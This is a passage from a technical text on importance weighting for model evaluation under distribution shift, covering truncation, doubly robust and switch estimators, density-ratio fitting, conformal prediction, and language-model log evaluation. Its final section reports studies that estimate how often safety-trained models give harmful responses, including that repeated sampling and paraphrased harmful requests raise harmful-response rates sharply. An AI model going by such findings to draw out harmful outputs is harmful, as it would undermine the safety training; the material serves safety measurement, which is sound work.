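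The estimate is unbiased if either factor is zero everywhere, which is why it is called doubly robust. Truncation is a deliberate error in the weights, so this formula also gives the bias it causes, which is the earlier formula for truncation bias with the average residual in place of the loss.

Suppose the outcome model is exact for chat and programming prompts but predicts a 35% error rate on legal prompts, where the true rate is 40%. With a ceiling of 10, the bias is (0.10 − 0.30) × (0.40 − 0.35), or −1 point, compared with −8 points without the model. If the model predicts 5%, the bias is still −7 points. If it predicts 60%, the bias is +4 points, so truncation can raise the estimate when an outcome model is used.

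A prediction of 5% is quite plausible. Only about ten in a thousand benchmark prompts are legal, so they may have little effect on a simple outcome model, which would predict close to the average error rate for them. That would make the model least accurate on legal prompts, where truncation relies on it most.

An outcome model doesn't narrow the guaranteed range by itself. With a prediction of 35%, the expected estimate is 14%. The true average on the missing prompts could be as much as 35 points below the prediction or 65 points above it, so the true overall rate could be up to 7 points below the estimate or 13 points above it. That gives 7% to 27%, the same range as without the model. If the evaluator can justify assuming that the prediction for the missing prompts is within 10 points of the truth, the range shrinks to 12% to 16%.

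Dudík and colleagues tested the doubly robust method on nine public classification data sets. For each example, they revealed only whether one randomly chosen label was right, and they estimated a classifier's error rate 500 times. A linear outcome model on its own had a large bias. Plain weighting and the doubly robust estimate were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimate had lower variance.

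However, even a perfect outcome model leaves a variance of 2.2/n when the weights have no ceiling. Normalising can't reduce this part of the variance either, but a ceiling can.

An outcome model may reduce error more than truncation does. In one set of simulations in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, weights could reach 200 and the ceiling was 50. Truncation reduced the median error of plain weighting from 0.111 to 0.090. The doubly robust estimate, which also uses an outcome model, had a median error of 0.038 without truncation and 0.037 with it.

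### Switching to the outcome model

*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Wang, Agarwal and Dudík, 2016) proposed using the outcome model alone wherever the weight exceeds the ceiling. The resulting "switch" estimate uses plain weighting or the doubly robust method for the other examples. If the outcome model always predicts zero and the evaluator uses plain weighting below the ceiling, switching is the same as trimming.

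In the running example, switching at 10 replaces the observed results on legal prompts with the model's prediction. A prediction of 35% gives an expected estimate of 13.5%, and a prediction of 5% gives 4.5%. The table compares root mean squared errors, in percentage points, for 1,000 benchmark prompts. All three methods use the doubly robust estimate below the ceiling, and the calculation assumes the office's share of each kind of prompt is known.

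| Predicted error rate on legal prompts (true rate 40%) | No ceiling | Truncated at 10 | Switching at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7 | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| 35% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 5.1 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

Switching is best if the prediction is good and worst if it is poor. Truncation falls in between in both cases because it still gives the observed legal prompts a third of their proper weight. The evaluator can't tell which row applies without knowing the true error rate on legal prompts, and ten examples give only a rough estimate of that rate.

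Wang and colleagues choose the ceiling automatically by minimising the estimated variance plus the square of the largest possible bias. For a loss between 0 and 1, that bias is the share of the target above the ceiling, which assumes that the outcome model is as wrong as possible. In the running example the share is 30%, so with a prediction of 35% the rule would switch only in samples of fewer than about 25 prompts. The true bias is 1.5 points, and switching would be better for samples of up to about 9,700 prompts. The rule protects against a bad model but misses much of the possible gain.

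They also justified this caution by proving that if the same situation rarely occurs twice in the data and the evaluator has no reliable outcome model, no method can improve on plain weighting by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If situations recur often, simple averages of past outcomes can do better than plain weighting. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) covers the simplest recurring case, in which the system faces the same choice every time. Switching is then optimal in the worst case up to a constant factor, and it reduces to plain weighting once the sample is large enough.

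In experiments on ten classification data sets, switching combined with the doubly robust method outperformed the alternatives overall, in some cases reducing the mean squared error by orders of magnitude. The automatically chosen ceiling did nearly as well as the best possible one. Wang and colleagues counted any squared error above 1 as 1, which favoured methods with very large weights, so the comparison probably understates the benefit. A competing method that estimated the bias less cautiously tended to rely on the outcome model too often.

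### Choosing how far to shrink

In *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019) asked which reduced weights would work best in the doubly robust estimate. The best choice depends on what the evaluator assumes about the outcome model.

A pessimistic evaluator assumes only that no residual exceeds 1. The bias is then at most the average reduction in the weights, and the variance is governed by the average squared reduced weight. To trade one against the other, the evaluator chooses the reduced weight v for each example to minimise

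2λ(w − v) + v²,

where λ sets the importance of bias. The minimum is at v = λ, unless w is already smaller. The result is ordinary truncation with a ceiling of λ, so truncation is the best choice for an evaluator who knows nothing about the quality of the model.

An optimistic evaluator assumes that the model's squared errors are small on average. The quantity to minimise becomes

λ(w − v)² + w²v²,

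which gives v = λw/(w² + λ). With λ = 100, a weight of 2.22 becomes 2.12, a weight of 10 becomes 5, a weight of 30 becomes 3 and a weight of 1,000 becomes 0.1. The largest weights almost disappear, so the estimate relies on the outcome model for those examples, much as switching does.

Su and colleagues compared the two formulas under 108 conditions, based on nine data sets with varying overlap and noise. With the best possible λ for each formula and an outcome model fitted to data, truncation was significantly better in about half of the conditions and the optimistic formula in about a quarter. With a model that always predicted zero, the optimistic formula was better in 51 conditions and truncation in 21. The names would suggest the opposite pattern. Su and colleagues recommend trying both formulas.

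Their results also show that shrinking the weights changes which outcome model is best. For the ordinary doubly robust estimate, it made little difference whether they fitted the model with equal weights, importance weights or squared importance weights. After shrinkage, squared weights worked best. They were as good as any alternative in 62 conditions, compared with 44 for equal weights. This makes sense because squared weights make the model more accurate on the examples whose residuals will contribute little to the estimate.

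*Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* chooses λ and the model together by minimising the estimated variance plus a squared estimate of the bias, or of an upper limit on it. Adding a safety margin to the bias estimate worked very well when outcomes had no random noise, but much less well when they did. In a test on ranked search results, the automatic choice reduced the mean squared error by a factor of at least 1.5, but the best possible λ did far better, so the paper leaves the choice of λ as the main unsolved problem. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) addresses this problem with a version of the switch estimate whose ceiling minimises an upper bound on the mean squared error, calculated separately for each system under evaluation.

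### Ordinary intervals with an outcome model

Ma and Wang's results show that a low mean squared error doesn't guarantee a valid confidence interval. Dorn (2025) proves in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?* that the usual interval can still be valid around a truncated doubly robust estimate, even when the weights have infinite variance. For this, the ceiling has to rise with the sample size at a suitable rate, and two sources of bias limit that rate.

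Where weights exceed the ceiling, the bias is at most the outcome model's error multiplied by the share of the target affected, and this share shrinks as the ceiling rises. Where weights are below the ceiling, the bias comes from errors in the outcome model multiplied by errors in the estimated weights. Raising the ceiling increases this second bias, because large weights magnify small errors in the probabilities. If the outcome model and the weight model both improve quickly enough as the data grow, some ceilings keep both biases small compared with the standard error.

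When k is below one half, it is enough for the largest errors of both models to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). The required rate approaches n^(−1/3) as k approaches 1. If the models improve too slowly, the share of intervals that contain the true value can fall to zero no matter what ceiling the evaluator chooses.

Dorn's rule sets the ceiling so that a bound on the bias equals an estimated standard error. It uses only the treatment records and the estimated probabilities, so an evaluator can fix the ceiling before seeing any outcomes. In simulations with infinite-variance weights, 93.5% of nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value with 10,000 examples, and 95.3% with 100,000. The estimates varied at most 10% more than the biased estimates from a fixed trimming rule.

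Dorn then re-examined a well-known study of right heart catheterisation, a procedure for measuring pressures in the heart. A common rule drops patients whose estimated probability of treatment is below 10% or above 90%, which removes 18% of this sample. With that rule, the procedure appears to raise mortality by 5.8 percentage points. Keeping all patients and truncating the weights gives 6.1 points, and the standard error rises only from 1.7 to 1.8. The two estimates imply an average increase in mortality of 7.4 points among the dropped patients, although the difference could easily be chance. The fixed rule did little damage here, and comparing the two estimates was an easy way to check.

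All of these intervals assume that the recorded inputs explain every relevant difference between the populations. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, cite evidence from studies at many sites that differences often remain after such adjustment, and that the resulting intervals can contain the true value much less often than they should. They treat the remaining differences as random, with no consistent direction. In the simplest version of their model, the difference between a source average and a target average has a variance proportional to

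1/n_s + 1/n_t + δ²,

where n_s and n_t are the two sample sizes and δ² measures the random differences between populations. If δ² is 0.001, it adds as much variance as a sample of only 1,000 examples would, however much data the evaluator collects. The model assumes that the same δ² applies to inputs and outcomes, so the evaluator can estimate it without target labels. On three multi-site data sets, their method reweights for the systematic differences and pools the two populations' inputs to average out the random ones. It had lower errors than standard weighting, and its intervals contained the true value more often where the standard ones had fallen short.

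## When the weights are estimated from data

The calculations so far treat the benchmark's and the office's shares as known. A developer usually has only a sample of prompts from each and has to estimate the weights. The samples need no labels, but large weights are hard to estimate because they belong to examples that are rare in the source, and the source sample contains few of them.

### Weights from a classifier

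One common method trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. The evaluator marks every source example 0 and every target example 1, pools them, and fits a model that predicts the mark from the input. Write h(x) for the predicted probability that an example with input x came from the target. With n_s source and n_t target examples, a perfect classifier's odds are

h(x) / (1 − h(x)) = (n_t × t(x)) / (n_s × s(x)),

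so the weight is

w(x) = (n_s / n_t) × h(x) / (1 − h(x)).

Suppose the developer has 1,000 benchmark prompts and 200 office prompts, of which 10 and 60 respectively are expected to be legal. The classifier should then give a legal prompt a probability of 60/70 of coming from the office. The odds are 6, and multiplying by 1,000/200 gives the correct weight of 30. If the developer forgets this factor, normalising cancels the mistake, but a ceiling applied before normalising will affect the wrong examples.

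Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, use weights from the same formula to recalibrate a classifier's confidence scores for the target, instead of averaging weighted losses. They then calculate the classifier's expected performance from the recalibrated scores. On 959 combinations of US census data sets and models, their estimates were more accurate than those from the existing methods they tested.

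### Least-squares fitting

Least-squares importance fitting skips the classifier and looks for a function v(x) as close as possible to the true weight. The aim is to minimise half the average squared difference under the source:

½ E_s[(v − w)²] = ½ E_s[v²] − E_s[vw] + a constant.

By the weighting identity, E_s[vw] equals E_t[v]. The unknown weight therefore drops out, and the evaluator can minimise

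(1/2n_s) × Σ v(x)² over the source sample − (1/n_t) × Σ v(x) over the target sample.

If v can take a separate value for each kind of prompt, the minimising value is that kind's share of the target sample divided by its share of the source sample. A sufficiently flexible classifier gives the same ratio. For continuous inputs, v is often a sum of smooth bumps centred on sample points, and the evaluator finds their heights by solving a set of linear equations.

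### Errors in the largest weights

If the two samples are the same size, the correct classifier probability for a legal prompt is 0.968, and an error of 0.01 in either direction changes the weight from 30 to about 23 or 44. For a chat prompt, the correct probability is 0.357, and the same error changes the weight from 0.556 to about 0.53 or 0.58. In general, a small error in the classifier probability h changes the odds by about (1 + w)² times that error.

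Estimating a weight by counting prompts has the same problem. A sample of 200 benchmark prompts contains two legal prompts on average. The table is for a developer who knows the office's 30% share, estimates the weight from these 200 prompts, and applies it to a separate set of labelled benchmark prompts. The other two weights are correct.

| Legal prompts among the 200 | Share of samples | Estimated weight | Model A's expected error rate |
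|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | undefined | undefined |
| 1 | 27% | 60 | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | 30 | 15% |
| 3 | 18% | 20 | 11% |
| 4 | 9% | 15 | 9% |

When the count is zero, a flexible classifier can separate legal prompts perfectly, so the odds it assigns them are infinite. Penalising extreme predictions keeps the weight finite, but the strength of the penalty then determines the weight's size.

The result is different if the 200 prompts are also the labelled ones. A weight of 60 is then the right correction for a sample with one legal prompt, because that prompt has to represent 30% of the office. With 1,000 labelled prompts and known office shares, weights estimated this way give a standard error of 4.7 points, compared with 5.3 for the normalised estimate with the true weights. Estimating the office shares from 200 unlabelled prompts raises the standard error from 4.7 to only 4.8 points.

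Economists have known since the early 2000s that estimated weights can be better than true ones. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proved a version of this result for prediction sets, a use of weights described below. The advantage can arise when the evaluator fits the weights on the same inputs being reweighted. To get the right standard error from resampling, the evaluator has to refit the weights on every resample. If the weights stay fixed, the standard error leaves out both this gain and the extra uncertainty from fitting on separate data.

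The usual way of training the classifier doesn't help with large weights. According to *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024), which constructs losses that do the opposite, common loss functions emphasise accuracy for small ratios over large ones. *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (2025) found in simulations that standard fitting could reliably identify which features affect the ratio only when the ratio had a maximum. A version that weights the examples during fitting succeeded with or without a maximum. Neither method can make up for legal prompts missing from the sample.

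### Two biases that a ceiling combines

If an evaluator truncates estimated weights, the result has two biases. Write w_τ for the true weight truncated at τ, and v for the estimated weight after the same truncation. The bias of the weighted average is

Σ s(x) · (v(x) − w_τ(x)) · L(x) + Σ s(x) · (w_τ(x) − w(x)) · L(x).

The first sum comes from errors in the estimated weights and can have either sign. It shrinks as the evaluator collects more unlabelled inputs, provided the fitted model can represent the true weights. The second sum is the bias from truncation, which more unlabelled inputs can't reduce.

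Suppose the developer finds one legal prompt among 200 sampled from the benchmark, estimates a weight of 60, and truncates it at 30. If legal prompts make up 1% of the benchmark, the true weight is 30, so truncation removes an overestimate and corrects model A's expected error rate from 27% to 15%.

But legal prompts might make up only 0.5% of the benchmark, in which case the weight of 60 is right. The same ceiling then leaves out half of the office's legal work and lowers a correct estimate of 15% to 9%. The probability of finding exactly one legal prompt is 27% if their share is 1% and 37% if it is 0.5%, so we can't tell from the sample which share is right. Another 5,000 unlabelled benchmark prompts would probably be enough to tell, since they would contain about 50 legal prompts at a share of 1% and 25 at 0.5%. Comparing weighted features with the target, as described earlier, also helps.

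### Relative weights

Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, avoid very large ratios by changing what they estimate. They compare the target with a mixture of target and source:

t(x) / (α · t(x) + (1 − α) · s(x)) = w / (1 − α + αw),

where α is between 0 and 1. This relative weight can't exceed 1/α, because the target itself makes up a share α of the mixture. The formula is the same as the harmonic correction described earlier, with α in place of λ. The difference is that Yamada and colleagues fit the bounded ratio directly to data instead of shrinking a weight they already have. Their criterion is the least-squares one above, with the average of v² taken over the mixture.

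The relative weight is much easier to estimate. With α = 0.1, its true value for legal prompts is 7.7, and its estimate falls from 10 when the sample contains no legal prompts to 6.3 when it contains four. The estimate of the ordinary weight is undefined with no legal prompts and 15 with four. Yamada and colleagues proved that their method's error depends on the largest ratio, which explains the advantage.

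Relative weights were proposed for measuring how much two distributions differ, in tasks such as detecting outliers. Those tasks use samples from both distributions, so the mixture is a legitimate reference. In performance evaluation, the labels come only from the source, and relative weights give biased estimates. With α = 0.1, the expected estimate of model A's error rate is 5.9%, or 7.6% after normalising. For model B it is 6.8%, or 8.8% after normalising, so model A again wrongly appears better.

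An evaluator can convert a relative weight r back into an ordinary one with (1 − α)r / (1 − αr), but this brings back the instability. With α = 0.1, relative weights of 7.7 and 8.7 become about 30 and 60, and a relative weight of 10 becomes infinite. Liu, Fan and colleagues therefore fit the relative weight, truncate it just below 1/α, and then convert it (*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, 2026). They proved that, with a truncation ceiling that depends on the sample size, the resulting weights converge to the true ones even if the true weights have no maximum. The proof requires a finite variance and a smooth relative ratio. They aimed to train regression models, for which they also need the size of the unlabelled sample to grow as a power of the size of the labelled one.

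### Weighting on chosen features

Using fewer features also makes estimation easier. In Mandoline, a method by Chen and colleagues, the user writes "slicing functions", which are yes-or-no rules such as whether a sentence contains the word "not". The method estimates weights from the answers to these rules instead of the raw text or image. Users can also state how often they expect a rule to be wrong, and the method adjusts for this.

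One of their 2021 experiments used photographs of faces. Blurry images made up 1% of the source and 30% of the target, the same shares as the legal prompts in the running example. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points. In the first two columns, the slices covered every feature the researchers had changed.

| Weights | Blurry photographs (ResNet-50) | Toxic comments | Textual inference on new genres |
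|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.74 | 1.62 | 6.2 |
| Classifier on all features | 0.53 | 0.03 | 5.5 |
| Least squares on all features | 1.76 | 0.39 | 6.4 |
| Mandoline | 0.16 | 0.12 | 3.6 |

On the photographs, estimating the weights by least squares on all features was no better than ignoring the shift, whereas using a single rule, "blurry or not", nearly removed the error in the estimate. But the image classifier was right on 97.5% of clear images and 91% of blurry ones, so even useless weights caused an error of less than two percentage points. Equally poor weights would cause a much larger error in the running example, where the error rates on chat and legal prompts are much further apart.

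The remaining bias comes from relevant changes that the slices don't capture. In a harder test, almost all of the target data were sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut in language models. Using one slice left an average error of 16.9 points. Adding three more kinds of slice reduced it to 5.9. Adding the output of an ordinary source-or-target classifier as a further slice reduced it to 0.6, so the two approaches can be combined.

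### Truncated weights in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that should include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 80%. The evaluator scores each labelled calibration example by how badly the model's prediction fits the true answer, for instance as one minus the probability the model gave that answer. The threshold is the score that 80% of the calibration examples don't exceed. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. Coverage is the share of new cases in which the set contains the true answer.

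If the population changes, the evaluator weights the calibration examples and chooses the threshold at which their normalised weighted share reaches 80%. For any fixed threshold, this share is a normalised estimate with a loss of 0 or 1, so errors in the weights affect it as they would an estimated accuracy.

Wang and Goel estimate the weights by clipped least-squares fitting, which minimises the usual criterion over functions that never exceed a ceiling. The result can differ greatly from truncating afterwards. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of the source and about 10% of the target, so that its true weight is about 101 and everything else has a weight of 0.9. About 61% of samples of 500 source examples contain nobody from the group. In those samples, if the evaluator considers only weights that average one under the source, ordinary least squares gives the group the highest possible weight,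 1,000, and everything else zero. Truncating at 50 afterwards leaves weights of 50 and zero. Fitting with a ceiling of 50 gives 50 and about 0.9, so only the group's weight is wrong.

The ceiling still removes part of the target, about 5% in this example, so Wang and Goel raise the coverage level they aim for by the estimated missing share, plus a margin for errors in fitting. An evaluator who wants 80% coverage would aim for a little over 85%. In the running example with a ceiling of 10, the missing share is 20%, so the evaluator would have to aim for 100% and include every possible answer in every set.

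They proved that if the family of functions includes the true weights, then with high probability the resulting coverage is at least the desired level and not too far above it. The required sample size depends on the ceiling and the complexity of the family, but not on how heavy the tail of the true weights is. But the constants in the proof are very large. With a ceiling of 10, guaranteeing an average weight error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires more than 30 trillion unlabelled source examples.

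In practice the method worked with far less data. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, with a coverage target of 80%, unweighted sets fell well short. Weighted sets came close on average, and those with clipped weights varied least between trials. High ceilings of 40 and 80 led to coverage well below the target. On data about crime in US communities, the opposite happened under one of the four shifts, where only unclipped weights and high ceilings avoided a large shortfall. Wang and Goel suggest that their family of functions didn't describe that shift correctly.

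Their analysis implies that if the fitted weights differ from the correctly truncated ones by at most ε on average, the missing-weight bound on a performance estimate widens by ε at each end. With ε = 0.05, model A's range of 7% to 27% becomes 2% to 32%. The evaluator can calculate the missing share from the fitted weights but can't observe ε.

### When truncation pays

Pournaderi's earlier paper, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), examines when a ceiling on the weights makes prediction sets smaller. In its main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target. Examples in the subgroup have a weight of 21, and all others have a weight of 0.99. The evaluator wants 95% coverage and raises the nominal coverage level above that to allow for sampling error and truncation bias. The best ceiling minimises this increase,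 which the evaluator can calculate before seeing any labels.

Ignoring the subgroup's extra weight lowers coverage by only 1 percentage point, and capping the weight at 5 lowers it by 0.8 points. The table shows how much wider the sets were than weighted sets with no safety margin. The last column is for unweighted calibration with a 1-point allowance for the shift.

| Calibration examples | Best ceiling | No truncation | Best ceiling used | No weights |
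|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 19.2% | 13.5% | 11.7% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 10.4% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| 20,000 | 21 (no truncation) | 4.8% | 4.8% | 7.2% |

The same reasoning applies to an error rate. Suppose a model fails on half of the subgroup's cases and 5% of the others. A ceiling of 1 then biases the estimate by −0.5 percentage points but reduces the mean squared error in samples of up to about 4,400 examples. With 2,000 examples, the typical error is 0.7 points with the ceiling and 0.9 without. Truncation is fairly safe here because the heavily weighted group is only 1% of the target. In the running example, the heavily weighted group is 30% of the target, and a ceiling of 10 stops being worthwhile at about 500 prompts.

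These results assume known weights. In a separate test with five features and a true maximum weight of 4.1, Pournaderi estimated the weights from 1,000 examples from each population. A logistic classifier, which had the correct form for this problem, gave a maximum weight of 6.5 and an average error of 0.12. A kernel method, which makes fewer assumptions, gave a maximum of 36 and an average error of 0.69. The kernel weights changed the coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points, because most of their errors involved features unrelated to the scores. Similarly, errors in the weights bias a performance estimate only if they are related to the loss, so the same weights could be adequate for one metric and poor for another. However, the kernel weights were useless for a guarantee, because a maximum of 36 required a safety margin of 20 percentage points, which exceeded the permitted miss rate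 of 10%.

Choosing the best ceiling also requires estimates of the missing share and the mean squared weight. Pournaderi's method selects the ceiling on one half of an unlabelled source sample and uses the other half to bound these quantities. With 10,000 source examples, the second half contains 2.5 members of the subgroup on average, only slightly more than the two legal prompts expected among 200 from the benchmark.

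## Importance weights in language model evaluation

Evaluators of language models often don't have to estimate importance weights from data. A language model assigns a probability to every response it could write, so the ratio of two models' probabilities for the same response is exact in principle. Researchers have used these ratios to evaluate new systems from another model's logs, but weighting has performed poorly there, even after stabilisation. They have also used the ratios to estimate how often a model gives harmful responses. Weighting can remove the need for most of the sampling in this case, but it can also miss some of the harmful responses while the usual diagnostics show no problem.

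### Judging new systems from another model's logs

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Eddie Landesberg and Manjari Narayan compared 13 ways of estimating the quality of five chatbot systems. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and had every system answer all of them. Llama 3.3 70B supplied the logs. The other four systems were a copy of it that differed only in its random seed, a copy with modified standing instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful system.

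Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-5 score every response between 0 and 1, and treated each system's average score as its true value. A much cheaper model also scored every response. The estimators relied mainly on the cheaper model's scores, corrected using a subset of the GPT-5 scores. The researchers varied the number of prompts and the size of this subset, and repeated each combination 50 times.

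They calculated the weights from the log-probabilities that both models assigned to the tokens of each logged response. Because the token ratios multiply, a few responses had most of the total weight, and the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual sample size for every system except the copy. They then stabilised the weights in four steps.

1. Normalise the weights so that they average one.
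2. Fit two curves that predict the weight from the cheap score, one that can only rise with the score and one that can only fall. Replace each weight with the curve's prediction, which gives two new sets of weights.
3. Mix these two sets with a third in which every weight is 1, in the proportions that minimise the estimate's variance.
4. If the variance of the mixed weights still exceeds 1, move them all towards 1 until it doesn't.

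The second step would add no bias if it replaced each weight with the true average weight of responses with the same score, because the estimate depends on the responses only through their scores. But the true average may not consistently rise or consistently fall with the score, and a few huge weights largely determine the fitted curves. The last two steps move the weights towards 1 only to reduce variance. The fourth also guarantees an effective sample size of at least half the actual sample size, since the ratio of the two is 1/(1 + the variance of the weights).

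| Method | Root mean squared error | Pairs of systems ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised weights | 0.160 | 38% |
| Stabilised weights | 0.025 | 47% |
| Fresh responses from each system | 0.026 | 94% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | 0.026 | 94% |

Stabilisation raised the effective sample size to over 80% and reduced the error by 84%, to about the same level as scoring fresh responses. Yet the stabilised estimates ranked pairs of systems no better than chance. The doubly robust estimate did well, but it also used fresh responses. Adding the weighted logs did not improve on fresh responses alone, and with unstabilised weights the ranking accuracy fell to 79%.

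### What nearly equal weights estimate

The published error leaves out the unhelpful system, while the ranking includes it. This suggests an explanation that Landesberg and Narayan don't give themselves: nearly equal weights pull every system's estimate towards the logging model's average. If the weights average one, then

estimate − logging model's average = Cov(weight, score),

which can't exceed the standard deviation of the weights times that of the scores. For the system with modified instructions, the stabilised effective sample size was 95%, so the weights had a standard deviation of 0.22. Its estimate could therefore differ from the logging model's average by at most 0.22 standard deviations of the scores, however good or bad the system was.

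Estimates of model performance can have a small error if the systems are similar. Suppose the logging model's true average is 0.75 and three other systems have true averages of 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74. An evaluator who reported 0.75 for all three would have a root mean squared error of only 0.019, but would have learned nothing about their order. If the evaluator also reported 0.75 for a fourth system with a true average of 0.48, the error would rise to 0.136.

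Landesberg and Narayan put the unhelpful system's true average at about 0.48, compared with about 0.75 for the others. Its stabilised weights had an effective sample size of 85%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.43. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.75 also have a standard deviation of at most 0.43. The weighted estimate therefore couldn't have fallen below about 0.57, however the weights were arranged.

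The third step may have made the ranking worse. The products of weight and score vary least when high scores get small weights and low scores get large ones. Minimising the variance therefore favours weights that fall as the score rises, whether or not the new system is worse than the old one.

### The test with an identical copy

The exact copy of the logging model should have had a weight of 1 on every response and an effective sample size of 100%. Its effective sample size before stabilisation was 26%, so the recorded log-probabilities must have been faulty.

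The table gives figures for each system. The tail shape k is the reciprocal of the paper's tail index, and the last column gives the share of logged responses that are typical of the new system, as defined below.

| System | Effective sample size before | Tail shape k before | Effective sample size after | Typical responses in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26% | 0.9 | 99% | 80% |
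| Modified instructions | 0.6% | 1.8 | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 3.1 | 82% | 19% |
| Unhelpful system | 0.4% | 7.7 | 85% | 26% |

Small errors in each token's ratio are enough to produce the copy's result. If the errors in the log weights were normally distributed, a standard deviation of about 1.2 for a whole response would reduce the effective sample size to 26%. In a response of 300 tokens, independent errors of about 7% per token would produce that standard deviation. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that the errors came from mismatched tokenisation, rounding, and variation between calls to the hosting service. They found only one hosting service that reliably returned the probabilities of an existing response, and the major closed-model providers didn't offer this for chat models.

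An evaluator can run the same test with little compute by weighting a model's logs as if an identical copy were replacing it. Stabilising the weights hides errors in the recorded probabilities, because it raised the copy's effective sample size to 99% without correcting any of them.

### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure partly to these faulty probabilities and partly to a lack of suitable responses in the logs. To measure the second problem, they define a set T of responses typical of the new system. Write a for the share of the new system's responses that belong to T, and b for the share of logged responses that do. The standard error of the weighted estimate is then at least

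(σ/√n) × (a/√b) × √(1 + χ²),

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the score for any one response in T, and χ² measures how much the weights vary within T. The bound follows in three steps.

1. The new system gives T a probability of a and the logging model gives it b, so weights within T average a/b.
2. Their mean square is (a/b)² × (1 + χ²), where χ² is their variance after dividing them by their mean.
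3. Only a share b of the logged responses belong to T, so noise in their scores contributes at least b × (a/b)² × (1 + χ²) × σ²/n to the variance. The square root of this is the bound.

In the experiment, T contains every response whose tokens are, on average, about as probable under the new system as those in the most typical 90% of its own responses, so a is 0.90. The researchers advise against relying on logs when b is below 0.70, and only the identical copy met that threshold. Its b of 0.80 is still suspicious, because b should be 0.90 if the two models are the same.

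For the larger model, b is 0.19, so a/√b is 2.1, and the shortage of typical responses roughly doubles the minimum standard error. But the reported factor is 24 for this system and 61 for the system with modified instructions, although nearly half of the logged responses were typical of the latter. Most of the increase must therefore come from uneven weights within T, and the evaluator calculates those weights from the same log-probabilities that failed the copy test.

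The bound is also uninformative if a response always gets the same score, because σ is then zero and so is the bound. It applies only to true weights; stabilised weights can have a much smaller standard error, in exchange for bias. The bound helps to explain why the original weights failed, but the pull towards the logging model's average seems to better explain why the stabilised weights failed.

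Landesberg and Narayan recommend generating fresh responses when possible. This method ranked 99% of pairs correctly when it used all the prompts and GPT-5 scores for only 5% of the responses, at a fourteenth of the cost of scoring everything with GPT-5. But the correction of the cheap scores has to hold for each new system, and it overrated the unhelpful one by 0.31. They suggest checking the correction with 50 to 200 expensive scores per system. Logs may still be enough for short outputs or nearly identical systems.

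### Rare harmful outputs

Estimating the probability of a rare outcome from fresh responses alone is inefficient. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Rico Angell and colleagues estimated how likely five safety-trained open-weight models were to respond harmfully to each of 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. When each model gave only its single most predictable response, four models responded harmfully to at most 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, the same four models gave at least one harmful response to between 18% and 74% of the requests.

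Angell and colleagues created their proposal by altering each model to make harmful responses more common. Because an altered model can differ so much from the original that the weights become unstable, they mixed its token probabilities with the original model's. They could also let the original model finish a response that the altered one had begun. Every token in the part it finishes has a ratio of exactly 1, so only the opening affects the weight. They used a tenth of the queries to choose the settings, aiming to match the original model's own harmful responses as closely as possible.

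The final estimate is the plain weighted average, which suits a proposal that often produces the rare event. It matched the results of direct sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 95% of direct samples of that size would contain no harmful response. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, with the largest advantage for the rarest behaviour.

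The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 direct draws per query, which is too few to measure small probabilities precisely. A measured probability of one in 1,000 is based on ten harmful responses, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. If the true probability is one in 10,000, about 37% of such checks would produce no harmful responses.

Angell and colleagues left out the queries for which direct sampling found nothing, which makes the remaining reference values too high on average. If the true probability of harm is one in 100,000, any nonzero reference value must be at least ten times that. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

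The estimates also depend on an automatic judge, which can make mistakes, and the method requires access to the model's weights. Each estimate applies only to the exact wording of a query. The researchers had another model write 25 paraphrases of each query, keeping the harmful meaning but not trying to defeat the safety training. The estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. Direct sampling supported the high estimates. When Llama-3.1-8B was sampled 100 times per query, it gave at least one harmful response for 11% of the original queries and 61% of the worst paraphrases.

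### A kind of harm that the proposal misses

An importance sampling estimate can be badly incomplete even when every probability is correct. For example, a model might respond harmfully to a query with probability 0.0001, with a fifth of that probability coming from a kind of response that the proposal hardly ever produces.

| Response | Probability under the model | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
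|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first kind | 0.00008 | 0.5 | 0.00016 |
| Harmful, second kind | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 2 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.49999 | 2.0 |

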